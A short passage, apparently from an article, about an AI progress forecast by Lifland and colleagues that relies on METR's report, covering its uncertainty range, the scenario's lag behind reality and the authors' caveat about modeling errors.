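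The new forecast depends mainly on METR's report, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to three times the historical rate. At the lower end, the scenario's five-month lag behind reality would probably disappear. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors, though they thought any errors were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.
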